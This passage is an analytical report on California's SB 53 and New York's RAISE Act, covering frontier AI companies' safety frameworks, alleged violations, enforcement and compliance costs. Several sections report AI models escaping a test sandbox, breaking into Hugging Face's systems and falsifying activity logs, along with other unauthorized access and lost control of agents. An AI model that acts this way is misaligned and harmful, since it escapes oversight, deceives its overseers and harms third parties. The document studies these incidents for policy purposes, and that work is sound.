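A public policy cannot replace a confidential filing with the state. Even if Anthropic had published everything it knew about a serious incident, it would still have had to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services once the law applied. Publication would not have replaced filing the internal-use summaries either.

The law also penalizes companies for breaking the kinds of promises they had already made. That gives them more reason to keep their promises, or to word them carefully.

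The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators could later compare it with what the public read.

Anthropic already had a channel for employees to anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 adds a set schedule of updates and includes violations of the law itself, which a channel for breaches of company policy might not have covered.

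The duties that only New York imposes have even less to do with safety documents. Developers could not meet its requirements to disclose ownership, pay fees or report incidents within 72 hours by publishing a framework or system card.

New York's requirement that a framework describe each topic "in detail" could be a problem for a company whose framework is brief. Google's section on internal governance, for example, is three sentences long. In it, Google states that it has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but not who can stop a release. That may be enough to describe an "approach", as California requires, but it gives little of the detail that New York requires.

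### How demanding the frameworks were

A company can cover every topic in the law and still promise very little. Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much twelve companies promised by scoring their frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process, and were adapted to AI from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave reasons and supporting passages for each company's score on each criterion.

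The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have earned 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall wasn't due to unsolved technical problems. The gap between this combined best score and the median was largest in governance, at 75 percent compared with 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

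The scores do not measure legal compliance. SB 53 does not require internal auditors, for instance, so a framework could score zero on several criteria and still be lawful. The study also measured written commitments, not whether staff kept them, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment.

Vague wording may make compliance easier. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. These phrases lower a company's score because outsiders can't predict what it will do, but they also make its promises hard to break, so a violation is hard to prove. The researchers add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

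The study is more useful for checking what companies said about each other. Anthropic's score was nearly twice the median, so the documents described as "similar approaches" differed greatly in strength. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) instead gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade for their frameworks, a C+, and gave Meta and xAI a D+. The index and the study share several category headings, so they are probably not fully independent assessments. Both still support the Legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

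### What companies published under the law

Companies revised their documents as the legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The revisions suggest that the older documents had not covered everything, but the European rules and more capable models also gave companies reasons to update them.

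The three leading companies did not all choose the same format.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Date | December 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 17 April 2026 |
| Separate from the voluntary policy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; later also harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

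Anthropic's compliance framework filled a gap in its older policy's coverage of cyber risks. Anthropic later added harmful manipulation, probably more because of the EU Code of Practice than SB 53, since the Code includes that risk and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't. OpenAI says its document serves both the EU and California rules.

OpenAI's framework sorts most risks into three tiers. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the second tier if it removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from scaling up their operations. It reaches the third if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also added nuclear and radiological risks, which its 2025 framework had not tracked. The company still concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats, arguing that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear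 weapon is classified and that the materials are hard to get.

OpenAI's document covers internal use more narrowly than SB 53 requires. OpenAI applies it to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 gives that risk as one example of what the section on internal use must address. Another would be an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack. OpenAI does describe controls on insiders in its section on security, so the omission may matter less in practice.

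Google made a similar choice more openly. For models that could substantially accelerate AI research or evade human control, version 3.1 requires an assessment before high-risk internal deployments as well as public releases. For misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, it requires one only before external deployments. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already address the danger from its own staff.

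### Why write a separate document?

Gaps in the earlier documents explain why the companies had to write new text, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI put theirs in new documents. A second document could mean that the first fell short of the law, and the missing thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's older policies give this explanation some support. But Google revised its existing framework instead, adding a governance section and a clearer process for deciding when a modified model needs new tests.

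Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary and soon changed substantially. On 24 February, about two months after the compliance framework came out, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 in a post that said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings. The new version dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

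Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53, the company could still have removed the pause commitment, as long as it published a justification. Anthropic explained the change publicly anyway, so keeping the policy separate from the framework saved it little paperwork.

Anthropic gained protection from penalties while a commitment was still in place, which matters most for promises it isn't sure it can keep. The pause commitment is an example, although Williams and Freund note that it always had an escape clause. Legal caution therefore seems a better explanation than a wish to avoid explaining changes. That caution may also benefit the public, because a company that faced penalties for every goal in its policy would probably set easier ones.

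OpenAI's reasons look much the same. Its compliance document is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific obligations. There were also practical reasons for a separate document, which assigns responsibility to one OpenAI company in the United States and another in Ireland and follows legal definitions that the Preparedness Framework does not use.

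The GovAI commentary on Google's framework argues that separate documents weren't necessary, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write one. A single document lets outsiders know which commitments apply. But Google's framework leaves the company much discretion. For example, it recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but allows Google to proceed with less if it judges the protection adequate. A company whose commitments are this flexible has less need for a separate voluntary policy.

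Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document weakens one argument for SB 53. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true only of commitments in the document a developer uses for compliance. Anthropic was open about dropping its pause commitment, but if that commitment appeared only in the voluntary policy, SB 53's rule on justifying changes did not require Anthropic to be open about it.

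A company's voluntary policy does not always cover more risks than its legal compliance framework. In July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page listed thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It listed cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats only under the compliance framework.

It can also be hard to tell which parts of a company's documents are binding. OpenAI published its compliance framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the meantime, Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was treating the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. The compliance framework did not settle the question, because it refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs its releases.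 It is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable. Even if it doesn't, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements in a company's voluntary policy.

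## Whether the companies' conduct matched their statements

The leading developers published safety policies and system cards before SB 53, but sometimes late, and for some models not at all. Since the law took effect, OpenAI has faced a public allegation that it broke SB 53, which it denies, and a lawsuit from California's Attorney General over a security breach in July 2026. By early December 2026, no finding of an SB 53 violation and no penalty had surfaced publicly against any company.

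### Late and missing documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In mid-April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

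Anthropic listed Google and OpenAI among the companies with approaches similar to its own. Both usually published these documents, but each decided for itself which releases were important enough to need one.

SB 53 removes some of that discretion, because the duty to publish a transparency report depends on the computing power used to train a model, not on whether the company considers it cutting-edge. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the law would have required a report. Google's argument might still partly hold, because SB 53's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that would be hard to argue for a model that ordinary customers were using.

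xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a finished version within three months, but that version came out only in August.

In his opinion piece supporting the RAISE Act, Bores accused labs of already shortening their safety evaluations. He did not name a company that had done so or cite a missed commitment, so his article adds little to these cases.

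### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

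The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework calls for, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. When a model is highly capable in cybersecurity, the framework calls for protections against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developers' intentions. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken both its promise and the law.

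OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. In the statements Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the framework but did not dispute that the law required the company to follow it.

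OpenAI's answer has two weaknesses. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it explained its reading in the system card published with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but a high benchmark score does not prove that a model has the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

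Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its clarification may have been a material change, which SB 53 requires developers to justify. If OpenAI narrowed the commitment rather than explaining what the framework had always meant, a note in a system card may not have been enough.

The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow a framework, so OpenAI could have violated the law even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

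Nolan reported that fines could reach millions of dollars. The state would probably have to prove several violations for fines to total that much, because legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill's late amendments.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not since announced a finding on the allegation, so the public record contains only the accusation and OpenAI's denial.

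Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his view, the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. But the case suggests that even a rule a company wrote for itself can be hard to enforce if it can be read two ways.

### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role, though SB 53 did not require it to. Politico reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services,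 told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported.

The reason lies in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories.

| Category | The July breach |
|---|---|
| Access to, or changes to or removal of, model weights, causing death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No sign of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
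| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported deaths or injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The breach clearly does not fit the first three categories. An earlier version of the bill might have covered it, because in September 2025 legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

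The deception category is less clear. The statute excludes a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported that the models had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

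Snow spoke before that report came out. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which does not specifically address the deception category. The state could still reasonably conclude that the falsified logs did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Its position is probably defensible, but depends more on that judgment than on the fact that the models were being tested.

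Under either reading, a developer can satisfy California's incident-reporting rules without telling the state about a model that escaped and attacked another company. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. Some companies therefore told the public more about such incidents than the law required.

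Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so even a broader definition of an incident would not have required OpenAI to report this one until it noticed what its models had done. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

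### OpenAI's commitment to halt development

The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI was following its own rules on dangerous models. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promised to stop developing any model that reached "Critical" capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several AI safety experts thought the models in the breach appeared to have reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only as "High".

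OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the classification. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the models, but he saw room for dispute because the framework refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach would qualify. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decides when a model has reached it, so it is hard to say whether the company broke its promise.

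He also returned to the February dispute, pointing out that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. That seemed to meet the autonomy condition OpenAI had relied on to explain the absence of safeguards. This raises a fair question about the July models, but it is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that may not have been capable of the same thing.

These questions could matter under SB 53 even though the breach did not trigger a report, because failing to follow a frontier AI framework is a separate violation. But by July OpenAI had its separate compliance framework, so a court would first have to decide whether the promise in the Preparedness Framework was legally binding.

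In August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Next Web reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This is some evidence that the framework can constrain OpenAI when the company itself judges a model dangerous enough. But the pause came after a public scandal, so it may not show what OpenAI would have done under less scrutiny.

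Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. KQED, citing the Future of Life Institute's latest index, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if a model approached certain limits. A company that does this openly has not misled anyone, but its earlier policy becomes a poor guide to what it will do.

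### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic lets outside researchers compare its voluntary reports with internal information. In August 2026 it published its second Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. METR then used a private version of the report and other internal data to examine the section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

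The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. However, the private version also said that it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

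The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her personal reading was that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it might cross the threshold imminently, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

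The denial in the August report was therefore firmer than the one in the private version. The published sentence was still consistent with the company's central estimate, and METR accepted the conclusion about risk. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to show from these facts that Anthropic made one. The case is better evidence that a company can leave an important uncertainty out of a long and generally candid document.

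The public can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main report from the same project, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, which is more than an outside evaluator could do without any access.

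In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed, against its own interest, that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, and had revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad and thought Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to.

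### Enforcement so far

None of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's known AI cases has relied openly on SB 53. In February 2026, he was building an AI accountability program and investigating xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot had made of people without their consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). That kind of harm falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

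After the Hugging Face breach, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

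California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law against business practices that violate other laws.

The older laws may suit the case better. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but SB 53's enforcement provision provides only for civil penalties. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about its security in general, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only those about catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own framework.

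The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the breach that its AI agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

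An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint instead accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If the problem is as widespread as OpenAI suggests, the case for treating its conduct as exceptional is weaker, but OpenAI could still have broken its own policies, as alleged.

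### How common are lapses?

The known cases show that even the companies with the most detailed policies followed them inconsistently. Because the public learns of a lapse mainly when the company discloses it or it affects someone else, these cases can't establish how often companies fall short.

The number of incidents a company has made public may reflect its openness more than its safety. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. KQED warned that the silence of other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta reported a case of its own within days. Anthropic would also have looked better in August if it had said nothing about its classifiers.

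The figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI has a similar limitation. The complaint does not include the number of tests the company ran, and there is no comparable count for other developers. It is also unclear how serious most of the incidents were.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a "consistent pattern" in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The group tracks policy changes and alleged violations across the major companies, so it is well placed to notice repeated problems. But watchdogs tend to record failures, and a list of violations leaves out the releases, rarely covered in the news, for which a company did everything it had promised.

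METR and Redwood Research had inside access for their report on the OpenAI breach, but they had to accept limits. They studied only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the models did than of whether OpenAI's staff followed company policy.

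California's officials may have more information, since developers must send them confidential summaries of risk from internal use. But at the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She did not accuse any particular company of a violation. In the Carnegie Endowment's November study of the law, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California would have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

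## What compliance costs and how much of it the laws add

For a leading developer, the paperwork and fees under SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably cost less than $1 million a year, which is trivial for companies of this size. This estimate is rough because no company appears to have published what it spends on complying with either law. It also leaves out the loss of flexibility, which may be the larger burden, since a company legally bound by its safety policy can no longer quietly drop part of it when competition makes that attractive.

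### Rinehart's estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from Rinehart, who wrote about the RAISE bill in June 2025 for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He had leading language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year work as effectively one full-time job, though at about 2,080 working hours a year, the first-year estimates range from about half a full-time job to one and a third.

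Three months earlier, Rinehart (2025) had tried the method on rules that already had official estimates. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with two California privacy rules and a proposed federal rule. The federal rule would have required companies with advanced AI models or very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

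| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California rule on risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rule on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that official estimates were probably too low. Claude's and Grok's estimates support that conclusion, but ChatGPT's first-year figures were often lower than the official ones. Rinehart didn't check any of these guesses against hours that companies had recorded, so the exercise couldn't show which were right.

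The official estimates were a weak benchmark. The federal figure of 333 hours comes from dividing a total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies, although the department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15. Several trade groups told the department that the total was much too low. Rinehart, who called all the estimates in his own article "heroic", also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates. It found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

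In June he took the wide range of answers on RAISE as a sign of how unpredictable the bill's costs were. The method may explain much of that range. The models' answers were guesses about an unspecified company, and their answers on the much simpler federal rule had already differed by a factor of four.

### Which version of the bill the models read

Rinehart's article describes a bill with yearly outside audits, protections for employees, and fines of 5 percent of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Those details match the bill Bores introduced on 5 March (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The version the Legislature passed in June dropped the audits and the section on employees and capped the fines at $10 million and $30 million. The final law lowered the caps to $1 million and $3 million.

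At least one of the models seems to have used a draft from between those two versions. In *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude conversation shared online, the top estimate for later years is 1,600 hours, the same as Rinehart's. Claude included audit costs, as in the March bill, but listed the fines from the June one. The most likely explanation for this mix is an intermediate draft, A6453-A, which is recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*.

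In the conversation, Claude broke its estimate down by task, so readers can see how much of the work is still required.

| Task | First-year hours | Required by New York's final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety plan | 400–600 | Yes |
| Keeping records of the plan and tests | 200–300 | In part |
| Publishing the plan and giving officials access | 150–200 | In part |
| Yearly outside audits | 300–400 | No |
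| Reporting incidents | 100–150 | Yes, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Protecting employees who report risks | 200–250 | No, but California has its own rules |
| General legal and compliance work | 400–500 | In part |
| Filing a plan before training a first frontier model | 150–200 | Not as a separate duty |

The three tasks marked "no" or "not as a separate duty" make up about a third of the hours. Claude also added the hours incorrectly. The tasks come to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, but it gave a total of 2,100 to 2,800. For later years they come to 800 to 1,115 hours, below its total of 1,200 to 1,600.

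On the other hand, the final law contains duties that Claude did not include, such as the internal-use summaries and the disclosure of a company's owners. Rinehart's range is therefore only a rough guide and could be too high or too low for the law that takes effect in January 2027.

Lawmakers could still bring back an audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law requires audits, but predicts that safety advocates will keep pushing for them. Gounardes introduced a bill on third-party verification in May 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026). If Claude's guess is about right, audits would take a company 300 to 400 hours of staff time in the first year, in addition to the auditor's fee.

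### Official figures and New York's fee

California's fiscal analyses cover only what the state would spend, so they don't show what compliance would cost developers. In August 2025 the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight staff and outside consultants to handle reports, investigate and enforce the law. The committee listed another $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that was also part of the bill but is unrelated to developers' compliance.

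Those figures were soon out of date. The committee was analyzing the July draft, which would have sent incident reports and audit summaries to the Attorney General. The Senate's floor analysis repeated the figures in September, although by then legislators had removed the audits and moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services.

Under the final text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, large developers must cover the state's costs of administering the law, including indirect costs, in "pro rata shares". The law gives no dollar amount and does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of companies or something else.

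California's figures give some idea of the scale. If New York's office cost $2 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000. That is more than the highest estimate for a later year's paperwork, assuming labor at $200 an hour. The law adds the whole fee, since no company would have paid it voluntarily.

### From hours to dollars

At an assumed $200 an hour, the top estimate of 2,810 hours for the first year of compliance comes to $562,000. That is about 0.003 percent of quarterly revenue for a developer assumed to take in $17 billion a quarter. Later years would cost between $56,000 and $320,000.

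The hourly rate affects the cost of compliance less than one might expect. California's economists assumed an average of $56.40 an hour for the clerks, compliance officers and lawyers who would work on risk assessments. The highest market rate Rinehart cites is $395 an hour, for contract software engineers.

| Hourly rate | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $56.40 | $60,000 | $158,000 |
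| $200 | $214,000 | $562,000 |
| $395 | $423,000 | $1.11 million |

Even $1.11 million is less than 0.01 percent of $17 billion. If the estimated hours were ten times too low, the paperwork would still be a minor expense for a company of that size.

The calculation leaves out several things that could cost much more:

- **Safety testing.** Claude counted the time needed to write down how a company tests its models, but not the staff and computing power needed to run the tests.
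- **Legal risk.** A single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, nearly twice the top paperwork estimate, before the company pays its lawyers. An investigation can be expensive even if the state never brings a case.
- **Management time.** Claude allowed 60 to 80 hours for senior managers to coordinate the safety plan. An executive's time is worth far more than $200 an hour, especially in the weeks before a major release.
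- **Delay.** SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day a model is released, so a company whose report isn't ready has to wait.

Delay could easily be the largest of these costs. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google might have had to finish its late model card sooner or hold the model back. A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in about $185 million a day. If a one-day delay cost it 1 percent of that, it would lose about $1.8 million, more than three times the paperwork estimate. A company can avoid this cost by starting the report earlier, so the law shouldn't cause much delay for a developer that already publishes its system cards on time.

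In a letter opposing SB 53, quoted in the Senate's floor analysis, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress also argued that publishing detailed reports would weaken a developer's competitive position, and that even explaining a redaction could reveal sensitive plans. The group did not estimate this harm in dollars. Its argument is weaker for companies that were already publishing long system cards, since they had presumably judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.

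### Does existing practice make the laws almost free?

The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Many readers would conclude from this that the law costs the leading companies almost nothing. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The company already does most of what the law covers.
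2. The law requires little beyond that.
3. The company would have continued without the law.
4. Being legally bound to continue costs nothing.

The companies' statements are mainly evidence for the first premise. They are good evidence about safety frameworks and system cards, although some documents were late or missing. They are much weaker evidence about duties toward the state.

#### How much work is new

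The new duties don't appear to take much work. A leading developer already had a safety plan and a routine for publishing it, so it would have spent most of the hours Claude estimated for those tasks anyway. By the same estimate, incident reporting and employee protections take 300 to 400 hours, and general legal work takes another 400 to 500.

Claude's estimates did not include the time needed for internal-use summaries, but the federal rule in Rinehart's earlier article is a reasonable stand-in because it would also have required quarterly reports. The models' estimates for that rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Adding everything together gives 980 to 2,040 hours, or $196,000 to $408,000 at $200 an hour. A $400,000 fee in New York would bring the total to at most about $810,000.

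This is probably an overestimate for companies that sell in Europe, because some of the work also serves the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI, for example, wrote one compliance framework for both the European and the California rules. If it would have needed most of that document for Europe anyway, the California rules added at most the work on the rest.

The same reasoning applies between the two states, but it can mislead. New York's law adds little cost for a company that already complies with California's, and the reverse would also be true. If supporters of each law treat the other as part of the baseline, both laws look nearly free, even though complying with the two together costs something.

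#### Whether companies would have continued

It is much harder to know what the companies would have done without the laws. Anthropic warned in 2025 that competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, and OpenAI had already planned for something similar.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are serious limits, but OpenAI's future practice still depended partly on how its competitors behaved. Its practice in 2025 is therefore an unreliable guide to what it would have done in 2027 without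 the laws.

Anthropic made a more concrete change in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. Until then, the commitment could have counted among the company's existing practices. It had an escape clause, so Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. Still, even the company with the highest-scoring framework withdrew one of its best-known promises within months of describing its practices as long established.

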